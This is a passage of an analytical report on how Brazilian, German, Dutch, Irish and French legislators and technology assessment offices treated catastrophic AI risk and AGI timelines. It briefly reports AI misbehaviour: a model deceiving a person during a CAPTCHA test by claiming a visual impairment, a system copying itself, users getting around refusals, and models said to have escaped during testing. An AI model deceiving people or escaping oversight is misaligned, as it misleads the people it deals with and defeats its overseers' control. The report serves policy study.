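The Câmara dos Deputados' *Plano de Trabalho* (2025) set out hearings from June to September, then a report, then a debate and vote in committee. The first subject was what counts as AI and how governments might regulate it. Data Privacy Brasil (2025), a rights group, counted 12 public hearings between 20 May and 30 September. The group also sent the committee its own proposals that September.

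A consular cable of 30 September 2025 from Itamaraty (2025), Brazil's foreign ministry, describes a delegation to San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. It included the three deputies with the most control over the bill (Ribeiro, Canziani and the committee's vice-chair, Adriana Ventura), as well as a senator, state officials, legislative advisers and people from Brazilian think tanks. The trip gave the deputies a chance that few legislators get to ask about frontier models in the city where companies build them.

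The report was late. On 9 June 2026, Motta ruled out a vote that week because Ribeiro was still writing it and because Motta wanted to talk to the Senate first, according to Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*. If deputies change the Senate's text, it goes back to the senators, who can restore what they passed in 2024. An agreement in advance would avoid that.

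In July the leadership postponed the vote until after the October elections. Startupi complained in *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) that companies faced both a regulatory vacuum and strict rules on AI from the electoral court. On 1 October the bill was still under discussion, with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). The title refers to a meeting in late September at which the American and Chinese presidents ruled out regulating AI.

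Copyright still got much of the attention. A debate in August was about how to protect journalism and authors without blocking innovation (Senado Notícias, *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate*, 2026). In November, *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026) explained what the bill would mean for news publishers.

The duties for general-purpose models have not changed since the Senate passed its version of the bill, the only one that either house has passed. Ribeiro could keep, rewrite or drop the section, and companies do not have to follow it in the meantime.

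Brazil does best on the fourth of the five tests, which it arguably passes. The Senate passed a specific measure on general-purpose models that could cover catastrophic misuse, although its definition of systemic risk emphasizes rights in general and does not single out the most capable models. The bill fails the fifth test because it is not law. There is no evidence from the Senate stage for the first three, and AGI timelines were not among the main themes of the Senate's hearings.

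At a business conference in Brasília on 11 November 2026, Ribeiro said that leaders of large AI companies, including American ones, were worried about rapid development and "the risk of loss of control", and he pointed to cases in which companies had struggled to control their own systems (Borges (2026), in *Regulação da IA é principal desafio, afirma Aguinaldo Ribeiro*). He cited the companies rather than a witness before his committee, so he seems to have learned of the warning, or at least decided it was worth repeating, because of events outside parliament.

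Ribeiro argued that ordinary legislation can't keep up with AI, so the law should contain flexible mechanisms that allow frequent updates. Bengio had given Canadian legislators much the same advice. Ribeiro also said that Brazil had no established regulatory models to follow. That claim was less convincing by then, because the EU's rules for the most capable AI models were already in force. A flexible law could let a regulator add tests for dangerous abilities later, but the regulator would need the power to demand them from a developer that had assessed its own model as safe.

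## Hearings in Germany, the Netherlands and Ireland

The German, Dutch and Irish parliaments discussed advanced AI while negotiators in Brussels settled the main rules for the whole EU. A committee of the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, asked experts in writing about the pause letter, but nobody mentioned the letter at the hearing that followed. Dutch members of parliament voted for research into AI safety and asked their government what it could do before the EU's AI Act applied. A new Irish committee made more than a hundred recommendations, the best known of which have little to do with frontier models.

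### Question 10

The Bundestag's digital committee held its hearing on generative AI on 24 May 2023, two months after the Future of Life Institute's pause letter and six days before the statement on extinction risk. It sent the experts 18 questions beforehand, most of them about the AI Act, jobs, copyright, labelling and Germany's competitiveness. In question 10 of the Bundestag's *Fragenkatalog* (2023), the committee asked how far the experts shared the letter's concerns and whether its demands made sense.

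Eight experts, none of them a specialist in catastrophic risk, and two senior officials took part. Parliamentary groups could propose witnesses. According to the Bundestag's *Liste der Sachverständigen* (2023), the Social Democrats proposed Christian Kellermann, who studies AI and work, and the Left Party proposed Catelijne Muller, president of the organisation ALLAI.

The experts could also choose which questions to answer. Helberger (2023) skipped questions 7 to 10 in *Antworten zu dem Fragenkatalog*. Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, answered question 10 on page 15 of his *Stellungnahme* (2023). He wrote that regulation should concentrate on immediate risks such as discrimination, data protection and liability, without ignoring long-term ones. He thought a moratorium could work only if every relevant developer joined and if it lasted long enough for governments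 to write sensible rules. He expected neither, given the rivalry with Russia and China and the disagreements within the EU.

Hacker was right that six months would have been too short, since the EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect more than two years after the letter. But his answer was almost entirely about the proposed pause. He didn't say how likely he thought the long-term dangers were, or what a legislator who took them seriously should do instead.

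The most relevant written evidence on human control came from Doris Weßels, a professor of business computing in Kiel. Question 16 asked what would follow language and video models, and where the greatest benefits lay. In *Stellungnahme für den Bundestagsausschuss für Digitales*, Weßels (2023) answered that the next step was AI agents, which split a complex task into parts and work through them largely on their own, and warned that they would bring new challenges for human control. She named AutoGPT, an experimental program built on GPT-4, as one of the first examples. She had skipped question 10, so she did not connect this warning to the pause letter, and no member asked her about it.

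### What the experts said in the room

No member asked about extinction, loss of control or AGI during the two-hour hearing. The Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 38. Sitzung* (2023) contains a handful of remarks that came near these subjects:

| Page | Remark | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Muller listed unexpected behaviour, such as a system copying itself, among the risks | No member asked about it |
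| 12 | Rasmus Rothe, chair of the German AI association, said long-term risks existed but nobody knew what they would look like | Members asked him about investment and Germany's appeal to companies |
| 21 | Anke Domscheit-Berg of the Left asked whether authorities should check foundation models before release, as Sam Altman had proposed in the US Senate | Muller said yes |
| 22 | Domscheit-Berg asked about malicious code and the discovery of security flaws | The federal cybersecurity office called the threat relatively high but solvable |
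| 24–25 | Hacker suggested testing whether a model would give instructions for a "biological bomb" | The next member asked about the G7 |

Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, came closest to disputing the idea behind the warnings. When a Social Democrat asked how society could agree on democratic values for AI, she replied that AI was not an alien that people had to beg to adopt their values (pages 16–17). People make it, she said, and each design decision reflects what they value. She gave the example of facial recognition that works badly because its developers trained it only on white faces.

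This explains bias well, because someone could have chosen different photographs, but it is less convincing for behaviour that nobody chose. Muller had just told the committee that such behaviour could emerge unexpectedly, and Malo Bourgon later explained to Canadian members how training can produce it. A member could have asked Wachter and Muller to settle the difference, which matters for the law. If Wachter is right, regulators should examine developers' decisions, but if Muller is right, they must also test the finished model for unintended abilities.

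Jonas Andrulis, head of the German developer Aleph Alpha, objected to rules for the models themselves. He said that people can write nasty letters on a computer, but nobody holds the manufacturer responsible. He added that he could neither foresee nor control what his customers did with his models. The German government took a similar position in the EU negotiations that autumn. The comparison is reasonable for fraud or insults, but a developer can find out whether its model can explain how to make a weapon without predicting what its customers will do.

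Hacker proposed that kind of test. Registered non-profit organisations, and perhaps a public authority, would try prompts on a model and report dangerous or illegal answers to the developer, who would have to fix them quickly. He said Germany could try this nationally while waiting for EU law. The proposal was the hearing's most concrete idea for reducing the risk of biological weapons, although he offered it mainly in answer to a question about disinformation.

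An obvious weakness of the proposal is that testers need access to the models. Helberger had pointed out in her statement that leading developers' terms of use prohibited reverse engineering and audits, and she wanted a legal exception for independent researchers. Hacker's testers would probably have needed one too. Even with access, checking a model's answers to prompts would help more against misuse than against loss of control, where the danger lies in what an agent does over a long task.

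Nobody forecast when AGI would arrive. Rothe said that even researchers close to the technology did not know what would be possible in 6, 12 or 18 months. He concluded that a fixed law would soon be out of date and that private certification bodies, like those that inspect cars in Germany, should approve models. His argument for flexible rules does not depend on how soon AGI arrives.

### A committee that looked to Brussels

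Tabea Rößner, the committee's Green chair, opened the hearing by describing the AI Act negotiations. She said the committee would soon return to the subject with a report from the government, and planned to invite someone from the European Commission. Members then asked what the negotiators should improve and whether the EU should first agree on rules with the other G7 countries. They treated regulation as mainly a matter for the EU, but one on which Germany had a say.

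They also had a formal way to use it. Under Article 23 of the German constitution, the Bundestag can adopt an opinion on a proposed EU law, which the government must take into account when it negotiates. The Left proposed such an opinion on the AI Act, with a title calling for "sustainable and socially just" regulation of AI. The committee had it on the agenda on 8 November 2023, a month before the final deal on the Act, according to the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 48. Sitzung* (2023). A member worried about weapons or loss of control could have used the same procedure to ask for strict rules on the most powerful models.

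A week later the committee received a government report on the Bletchley summit (Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 49. Sitzung* (2023)). After the EU had agreed on the act, the committee held a hearing on 15 May 2024 about how much leeway the act left to Germany (Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 63. Sitzung* (2024)). Experts returned on 23 March 2026 to discuss the government's bill to implement it (Fetic, in *Schriftliche Stellungnahme* (2026)).

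On catastrophic risk, Germany met the first two of the five tests, and it did slightly better in the written material than in the spoken hearing. Hacker's example of a biological weapon put a catastrophic danger on the record, though only in passing, and question 10 counts as a legislator's question about the warnings. The 2023 hearing led to no committee report on the warnings and no proposal on the most capable models. On AGI timelines, Germany met none of the tests.

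### A unanimous vote in The Hague

Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz, a member of the Dutch House of Representatives for the liberal party D66, proposed a motion asking for more scientific research into AI safety. The House adopted it unanimously, according to *AI existential risk and what to do about it*, Pakhuis de Zwijger's programme for a public debate in Amsterdam. She took part in the debate with Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, Joep Meindertsma of the campaign group PauseAI, and Connor Leahy, who later testified in Canada.

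The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that tries to inform the public about threats to humanity's survival, streamed the debate on its YouTube channel and helped give a sympathetic legislator an audience. The debate cannot explain the motion, because the House voted before the organisers announced the debate. The group took part more directly in the Australian inquiry, to which it made a submission.

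The unanimous vote is also weaker evidence of concern than it sounds, because research places no duty on companies, and a party that doubts the danger can support it to find out whether the danger is real. A Dutch motion expresses the House's wishes but doesn't bind the government. Still, the Dutch research proposal got its own vote, unlike the Japanese request for alignment research.

Another member went much further in an initiative note, a policy paper that a member submits for the House (Tweede Kamer) to debate. The member asked the government to work for a worldwide coalition that would ban AI posing too great a risk to human dignity, and used the arms-control term "non-proliferation". This proposal resembles the treaty that Leahy requested in Ottawa. But "human dignity" could refer to intrusive surveillance as easily as to extinction, and the note's first proposal was a tax on companies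 that replace workers with AI.

### What can we do before the law applies?

Dutch members returned to the dangers of AI in June 2024, after current and former employees of leading AI companies published an open letter about them. The letter mentioned loss of control and human extinction, and the Dutch broadcaster NOS reported that the employees considered OpenAI reckless. In written questions published by the Tweede Kamer (2024), members asked what the government could do to reduce AI's risks until the AI Act fully applied. They asked whether the government could already act against practices the act would later ban, and how to prevent generative AI from becoming dangerous.

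These were sensible questions, since the act's duties for the most capable models were still more than a year away. The government's reply, also published by the Tweede Kamer (2024), explained what the act would require, including strict rules for AI meant to influence elections. This is useful, but election rules do little about a model that escapes its developer's control.

The same month, the government answered questions about its generative AI policy that members had submitted more than four months earlier, on 16 February. The joint group of GroenLinks and the Labour Party (PvdA) had written that it remained critical of rolling out the technology because the possible risks were so great (Tweede Kamer, 2024). The digital affairs committee could be even slower. When it met State Secretary Zsolt Szabó on 30 January 2025, the agenda in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat*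 (2025) included two ministerial letters from 2021. One concerned an opinion by the EU's data protection authorities on a draft of the AI Act written before ChatGPT existed. A committee with a backlog of more than three years would struggle to respond to a forecast of human-level AI within two to five years.

In June 2025 the Adviesraad Internationale Vraagstukken (2025), an official adviser on foreign policy, noted that some experts portrayed AI as an existential danger to humanity. Its advice, which was about democracy and the rule of law, mentioned this as one source of public unease.

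By then the House was also discussing AI as an economic opportunity. Claire Martens-America, a member of the liberal VVD, asked the economic affairs committee for a round table on how the Netherlands could make the best use of AI (Tweede Kamer's *Initiatief rondetafelgesprek / hoorzitting*), which took place on 26 March 2026. KickstartAI (2026), a foundation set up by a supermarket group, a bank, an airline and the national railway, told members that AI was not a race to be won, and that the difficulty was getting organisations to use it. For another round table, on supervision, a *Position Paper rondetafelgesprek over toezicht en normuitleg AI* emphasised cooperation among sector regulators, which suits AI in a bank or hospital better than a general-purpose model.

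The Dutch House meets the first two tests for catastrophic risk, because members took up a public warning and questioned the government about it. The advisory council's remark does not meet the third test, because the council is not a parliamentary committee. Whether the House meets the fourth is arguable. The motion was about safety research in general and the initiative note was about dignity, so neither clearly proposed a measure against catastrophe, though both came closer than anything in the German hearing. None of these Dutch texts contains an AGI timeline.

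### Ireland's 124 recommendations

The enterprise committee of the Irish parliament, the Oireachtas, had been studying AI in the workplace. In October 2023 it decided that the subject was too broad for existing committees and recommended a special one (Oireachtas, 2023). The resulting Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Malcolm Byrne, began hearings in June 2025.

The committee's first interim report, published that December, made 85 recommendations based on seven public meetings, according to William Fry's *Oireachtas Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence Publishes 85 Recommendations*. RTÉ, the national broadcaster, reported that the committee wanted to become permanent and to have a national AI Office lead the government's approach. The committee also recommended a citizens' assembly on AI (Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics*).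 Several recommendations were about social media, including systems that lead children towards ever more harmful content, according to the Irish Examiner's *Government should set up national AI office to deal with 'harms'*.

Liam Herrick, head of the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission, told the committee that poorly regulated AI could harm privacy, dignity and equality, and warned against a campaign to weaken regulation for the sake of profit. His concerns did not depend on how capable AI might become.

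The Oireachtas committee published a second interim report, with 39 more recommendations, on 9 June 2026. It wanted the AI Office to be independent and not part of a government department, according to Foxxe Labs' *Irish Oireachtas Committee Demands Independent AI Office as August Deadline Looms* (2026). Greg Sadler had made a related argument in Australia.

None of these recommendations specifically addresses frontier models, weapons or loss of control, and none mentions an AGI timeline. Ireland therefore does not clearly pass any of the five tests for either claim. Someone may still have raised catastrophic risk in one of the seven meetings, because short accounts of so many recommendations leave out most of the testimony. If so, the warning had little influence on the committee's main proposals.

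Irish committee members wanted Ireland to treat the EU's AI Act as a "minimum baseline", according to eolas Magazine's *Enabling AI regulation*, but the act limits how far a member state can add restrictions. Although OpenAI has its European headquarters in Dublin, the power to demand its safety tests under the act belongs to the European Commission. An independent Irish office with good technical staff could supervise how employers, schools and public bodies use AI. If the committee wanted stricter testing of the models themselves, it would have to persuade the Irish government to seek it in Brussels.

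## What parliamentary technology assessment offices wrote about generative AI

Legislators seldom have the time or training to work out which expert is right when witnesses at a hearing disagree, but some parliaments can turn to a technology assessment office, which studies new technologies for them. Between April 2023 and November 2024, offices in Germany, the Netherlands and France published studies of generative AI. The German author mentioned the pause letter in a footnote. The Dutch researchers described both sides of the argument about extinction without taking a side. The French authors, who were legislators themselves, wrote about a dozen pages on it and thought extinction even less likely than AGI.

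### Assessors and witnesses

Assessors consult people who disagree, compare their evidence and tell legislators how much to rely on it, whereas a witness gives an opinion, often in a few minutes. A political party may have proposed that witness because it knew what the opinion would be.

The Rathenau Instituut, the Dutch parliamentary technology assessment office, interviewed eight experts for its study of generative AI. One of them, Catelijne Muller, was also a witness at the Bundestag's 2023 hearing on the subject.

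The offices differ in who directs them. A research institute in Karlsruhe has run the German office, TAB, since 1990, and a group of Bundestag members oversees its studies. The Rathenau Instituut advises Dutch politicians and encourages public debate. The French office, OPECST, consists of 18 deputies and 18 senators, who write its reports.

| | TAB | Rathenau Instituut | OPECST |
|---|---|---|---|
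| Who asked for the study | The Bundestag's research committee | The Dutch interior ministry | The governing bureaus of both chambers |
| Who wrote it | A staff researcher | The institute's researchers | A deputy and two senators |
| Published | April 2023 | 2023, in English in March 2024 | November 2024 |
| Some of the evidence | Literature and two workshops | Literature, workshops and eight interviews | A comparison with 17 other AI strategies |

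Norway's Board of Technology, Switzerland's TA-SWISS and the European Parliament's research services do similar work. The offices share methods and publish together through the European Parliamentary Technology Assessment (EPTA) network.

### Footnote 67

The Bundestag's research committee commissioned its ChatGPT study on 10 February 2023, according to TAB's *Study launched on the impact of ChatGPT and comparable systems* (2023). The study appeared ten weeks later. Albrecht (2023), in *ChatGPT und andere Computermodelle zur Sprachverarbeitung*, explained that the schedule left no time for the outside expert reports the office usually commissions. He relied mainly on published literature and held two online workshops, one with colleagues from the Karlsruhe institute and one with assessors from other countries. He also used social networks and online media more than usual. He aimed to collect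 knowledge and critical questions quickly, with less emphasis on settled scientific evidence.

He stopped collecting information on 24 March, two days after the pause letter appeared, but the letter was one of the few things he added later. In the closing chapter, he wrote that several groups of experts had called for more reflection on language models, apparently with very different intentions. Footnote 67 links to their appeals. The pause letter comes first, with two critical responses, one of them a university press release arguing that a pause in training would not help. Next is a petition for a "CERN for open source large-scale AI research", which called for more large models to be built in public. The passage does not explain what the signatories of the pause letter feared.

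Albrecht could hardly have assessed the letter properly in four weeks. His choice of risks also reflects the committee's request for a study of ChatGPT. His summary lists machine-written text that readers can't recognise as such, spam, phishing, disinformation and the unequal benefits of a tool that takes skill to use, but it does not list weapons or loss of control.

Albrecht did describe a dispute that matters to both. Some researchers think language models only imitate understanding by assembling words according to statistical patterns. Others think new abilities come from the models' size and that larger ones could go further. Albrecht did not take a side. He added that even experts who understand how developers build these systems fail to explain or predict their behaviour scientifically. Malo Bourgon later made much the same point to Canadian legislators, as a reason to expect a loss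 of control.

In an essay on his profession, Albrecht describes the assessor as an "honest broker" who looks at opportunities and risks with as few preconceptions as possible and also counters hype. These two aims can conflict. The ChatGPT paper cites voice assistants such as Alexa as a technology that fell short of expectations. That is a good reason to doubt a sales forecast but a weaker reason to doubt a warning, because a product can disappoint most of its buyers and still help a few people do serious damage.

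The paper is also the clearest case of an assessment that reached a parliamentary debate. According to TAB's *Study on ChatGPT for the German Bundestag* (2023), it was the basis for a public session of the research committee on 26 April, to which members had invited several experts. The committee debated the technology without a bill before it. Four weeks later the digital committee held its own hearing.

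### Both sides in a box

The Dutch interior ministry asked for a short study for policymakers and politicians. The researchers interviewed eight experts, including a professor of AI, two ethicists and several lawyers. None came from the groups that campaign on extinction risk, although one such group, the Existential Risk Observatory, was active in the Netherlands.

The Rathenau Instituut's *Generative AI* (2024) discusses AGI in a box on page 11. It describes AGI as systems that can do so many tasks so well, and reason in such a structured way, that they become highly autonomous. Such a system might pursue goals on a large scale that its developers and users never intended. According to the report, some technology companies and experts therefore warn of a risk to humanity's existence, while other experts call the path to AGI speculative and say that discussing it distracts from unreliable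 answers, disinformation, bias and a lack of transparency.

The researchers then wrote that, whatever the models might eventually do, they were no longer "narrow" systems built for a single task. This is true, but it doesn't answer the question. They did not say how many experts took each side or which side had the better evidence, and in their conclusion they again noted only that views diverge widely. A member of parliament who had heard two witnesses disagree would have learned from the box only that such disagreement was common.

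In the study's section on reliability, the researchers described a model that asked a person to solve an online test meant to keep out robots. When the person asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a visual impairment. The researchers said such examples explain why some people fear a long-term risk that nobody can calculate. OpenAI had reported the episode in its paper on GPT-4. It happened during a test that people had set up and helped to run. The episode showed that a model could deceive someone to finish a task, but not that it would start such a task by itself.

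The same section has one sentence on people who might ask a model how to make bombs, dangerous chemicals or other weapons. The researchers noted that developers train models to refuse and that users often find ways around the refusals, then moved on to deepfakes. Earlier in the study, they described AI that can search among 10²³ to 10⁶³ possible molecules for new medicines. They presented this only as an opportunity, although someone could use the same kind of search to look for poisons.

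### Do dangerous abilities arrive suddenly?

The Dutch researchers also reported a finding from Stanford University that bears directly on the warnings. When the Stanford researchers measured performance in a different way, they found that language models improved step by step as they grew, rather than suddenly acquiring new abilities at a certain size, as many people had believed.

A simple example shows how both descriptions can fit the same model. Suppose a task has ten steps, and the model must get every one of them right. If its chance of success at each step is p, and the steps are independent, its chance of finishing the task is p¹⁰. For p = 0.8 and p = 0.95, that gives:

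0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

A tester who scores single steps sees success rise modestly from 80% to 95%, while one who counts only finished tasks sees it jump from 11% to 60%.

This is partly reassuring, because if abilities grow gradually, testers who measure the right steps could see a dangerous one coming. Jérémie Harris had told Canadian legislators that nobody could predict which abilities a larger model would have. Even then, testers would have to know which steps to measure, and because the harm depends on the finished task, the time between a first warning and a usable weapon could still be short. The Rathenau researchers wrote that existing methods were unsuitable for testing what these systems can do.

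### What the Dutch researchers recommended

The institute's first recommendation was that the state should be able to take harmful generative AI off the market. It also suggested strengthening the EU's AI Act, which was nearly finished, with a permit system requiring a supervisor's approval before release, and it wanted public money for basic research on how models work internally. Someone worried about extinction could have asked for all three measures, but the institute justified them mainly by the risks to privacy, equality, work and democracy.

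A recall works for a chatbot that runs on its maker's computers, but it can't retrieve a model that people have already downloaded. Albrecht writes that Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA model in early 2023, and that unknown people soon put it on the open internet. For models like that, only the permit would come early enough.

In its annual report for 2023, the institute wrote that members of the Tweede Kamer had received its short studies of new technologies enthusiastically. This is the institute's own account, and it doesn't show that any member used the study of generative AI in a motion or amendment. According to the same report, a committee that had evaluated the institute urged it to be less modest and to take positions in public debate, which would have been good advice on AGI.

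### Three camps in Paris

The bureaus of the French National Assembly and Senate asked OPECST in July 2023 to study new developments in AI. The rapporteurs were Alexandre Sabatou of the far-right National Rally, Patrick Chaize of the conservative Republicans and Corinne Narassiguin of the Socialists. According to OPECST's *Compte rendu n° 198* (2024), the office met on 28 November 2024 to examine their report.

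In *ChatGPT, et après ?*, Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin (2024) make 18 recommendations, including five for the international AI summit in Paris in February 2025. They open their summary with the image of a spectre haunting the world, echoing the *Communist Manifesto*. They say that AI feeds both irrational fears and excessive expectations, and attribute some of each to science fiction.

In the full report, Sabatou and colleagues spend pages 171 to 182 on AGI and existential risk, under a heading that refers to *The Terminator*. They sort the participants in the debate into three camps:

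- Techno-pessimists think AI threatens humanity's existence, and want either a moratorium or transhumanism, the enhancement of people by technology.
- Moderate pessimists see a threat that preventive measures can deal with.
- Techno-optimists see no threat and want development to continue calmly under pragmatic rules.

The first camp gets about five pages, and the other two share little more than one. This is odd, because most of the proposals that legislators elsewhere took seriously, such as safety institutes, registries and tests before release, belong to the middle camp. A person can also be pessimistic about the danger but moderate about the remedy, as Geoffrey Hinton is.

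The rapporteurs' main argument is about probability. They consider AGI possible but not certain, and conclude that existential risk is less probable still. For a disaster that requires AGI, this has to be right:

P(disaster) = P(AGI) × P(disaster if AGI arrives)

The second factor can't be more than 1, so the product can't be larger than the chance of AGI, but it can still be large enough to matter. A legislator who put the chance of AGI at 50%, and the chance that AGI would end in disaster at 2%, would get a 1% risk (0.5 × 0.02). Few governments would accept a 1% risk of extinction from a power station. The argument also leaves out disasters that don't need AGI, such as a biological attack.

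The rapporteurs gave two reasons for doubting AGI. They considered its scientific foundations fragile, including the "scaling laws", which describe how models improve as developers add computing power and data. They also cited Yann LeCun of Meta, who thought current AI was very far from surpassing people because it lacked common sense and any real autonomy. In the summary, they contrasted his view with that of Elon Musk, who wants people to merge with machines to compete with AI.

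Musk was a convenient opponent because his proposed remedy is eccentric and his company xAI was building some of the models that the summary describes. Hinton or Yoshua Bengio would have been a stronger choice, since neither was selling a model. According to the same summary, the main innovation of 2024 was systems that carry out a series of actions by themselves. LeCun probably meant a deeper kind of independence than this, but a company can lose control of a system that merely carries out a long task badly.

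France passes the third of the five tests for catastrophic risk because legislators wrote the French report for a parliamentary body. The German and Dutch studies don't count for that test because neither came from a committee or rapporteur. The French summary gives no date for AGI.

### What nineteen offices chose to study

In October 2024 the EPTA network published *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy* in Oslo. Nineteen members and associate members each wrote about their own country or region. The report is on the website of the Norwegian Board of Technology, which led the network that year.

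According to EPTA, all the contributors worked on the same three topics: elections and public debate, the use of AI in parliaments and public services, and the democratic control of AI. The reason for this choice is clear from the first set of questions, where EPTA pointed out that half the world was going to the polls in 2024. It asked each office whether anyone had used AI in political campaigns there and whether this had caused controversy. The Australian Senate had extended its inquiry that year for a similar reason.

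The joint report is therefore good evidence of what the offices thought most urgent for parliaments, but it gives little indication of their views on extinction, since an office can write a chapter on deepfakes because someone has asked about them.

In the project's description, EPTA noted that large technology companies were leading the development of generative AI with the explicit goal of creating machines that could match or surpass human intelligence. It treated this as a problem of democratic governance, because these companies had knowledge and resources that public bodies lacked. Witnesses such as Bourgon and Connor Leahy asked instead whether the companies could control such a machine at all, which they would have to do for democratic oversight of them to help.

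(The German edition of the summary, EPTA's *Künstliche Intelligenz und Demokratie?* (2024), is a translation made with the help of the AI service DeepL.)

### Is extinction too speculative for an official report?

The critics in the Dutch box called AGI speculative, and the French rapporteurs found its scientific basis weak. A related objection is that there is no accepted method for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. Surveys of researchers exist, but the one Alexandra Geese cited in the European Parliament had a low response rate, and knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting. If an official body published a figure of 5% or 0.1%, readers would trust it more than it deserved.

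That is a good reason not to publish a figure, but not a good reason to leave the subject out, and the offices were less strict about other subjects. The Rathenau researchers discussed whether the law should protect freedom of thought from AI that reconstructs images from brain scans, although they noted that the method worked only on the person whose scans had trained the model. Sabatou and colleagues found the effect of AI on jobs hard to measure but still called ambitious retraining policies indispensable.

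An assessor can also divide a scenario into steps and report which of them anyone has observed. For a biological attack, the assessor would ask, for example, whether a model gives usable instructions, whether its safeguards hold, and whether a buyer can get the materials. For loss of control, the questions would include whether models deceive people, whether they can copy themselves, and what access companies give them. The *International AI Safety Report* does roughly this. Legislators would learn more from this approach than from a list of the camps in the debate, although it doesn't produce a probability of extinction.

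### Does it distract from present harms?

This objection is stronger for a committee, which has few hearing days, than for an office, which can add a chapter to its report. The French rapporteurs wrote a dozen pages on existential risk and still covered jobs, health, copyright, energy and the French language at length.

Offices have less control over how the press covers their reports. The Australian committee wrote four paragraphs on frontier models, and one trade magazine made them the headline. An office that discusses extinction has to expect newspapers to report little else, which may be a reason to be careful with its summary. But if it leaves the subject out, members will still hear about extinction from campaigners and company executives, and they will have no independent account to compare with those claims.

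Some remedies also address both sets of concerns. If a supervisory authority must approve a model before release, it can test for discrimination and for help with weapons in the same examination. The two tests would need different specialists, so the authority could still run short of money.

### Who profits from the warning?

The offices gave some reasons to suspect that companies benefit from warnings of extinction, though in passages about other topics. Albrecht reported that observers suspected companies of building very large models partly for marketing or technological supremacy. The Rathenau researchers wrote that outsiders could hardly check developers' claims because companies kept their data and methods secret.

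Commercial interest could influence any claim a company makes, including the claim that its model is safe. A developer may attract investors by exaggerating the danger or avoid regulation by playing it down. OpenAI resisted a high-risk label for GPT-3 in the EU, and its chief executive later signed the extinction statement. Commercial interest is a reason to ask for evidence from people who don't sell AI and to give them access to the models, but it doesn't show which of a company's statements is false.

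### The case for including it

Supporters of covering catastrophic risk in these reports usually argue that the harm would be so large that even a small chance of it deserves attention. That argument alone would justify a chapter on any imagined disaster, provided it was large enough. It also needs a plausible account of how the disaster would happen and some sign that the early steps are possible.

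The companies' stated goal is relevant, even though it doesn't show that they will succeed, because legislators normally want to know what an industry is spending billions of dollars to build, especially if its own leaders say the result could be dangerous. The deception in the robot test is a small piece of evidence about what models can already do.

A parliamentary technology office should also tell members that prominent scientists disagree about whether AI could end human life, because its job is to inform them about technology. All three offices did this to some extent. The Dutch study went no further, but legislators also need to know why the experts disagree and what findings would change the experts' minds.

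### Second thoughts

The French office returned to the subject in its 2025–26 session. At a hearing organised with two of the rapporteurs, Sabatou and Narassiguin, a speaker for OPECST said that some developments were arriving faster than its members had imagined. The members wanted to understand "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before they answer, and "world models", which represent how the physical world behaves and might replace language models. The speaker said that people were already talking about a third AI revolution, three years after ChatGPT.

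Reasoning models weaken the rapporteurs' argument about scaling laws, because AI can keep improving by computing for longer during use, even if larger training runs bring smaller gains. The 2026 disclosures about models that escaped during testing weaken LeCun's point about autonomy even more.

New projects by the network's members include a German study of the potential and risks of AI agents (EPTA, 2026). Doris Weßels had predicted such agents in her 2023 evidence to the Bundestag.
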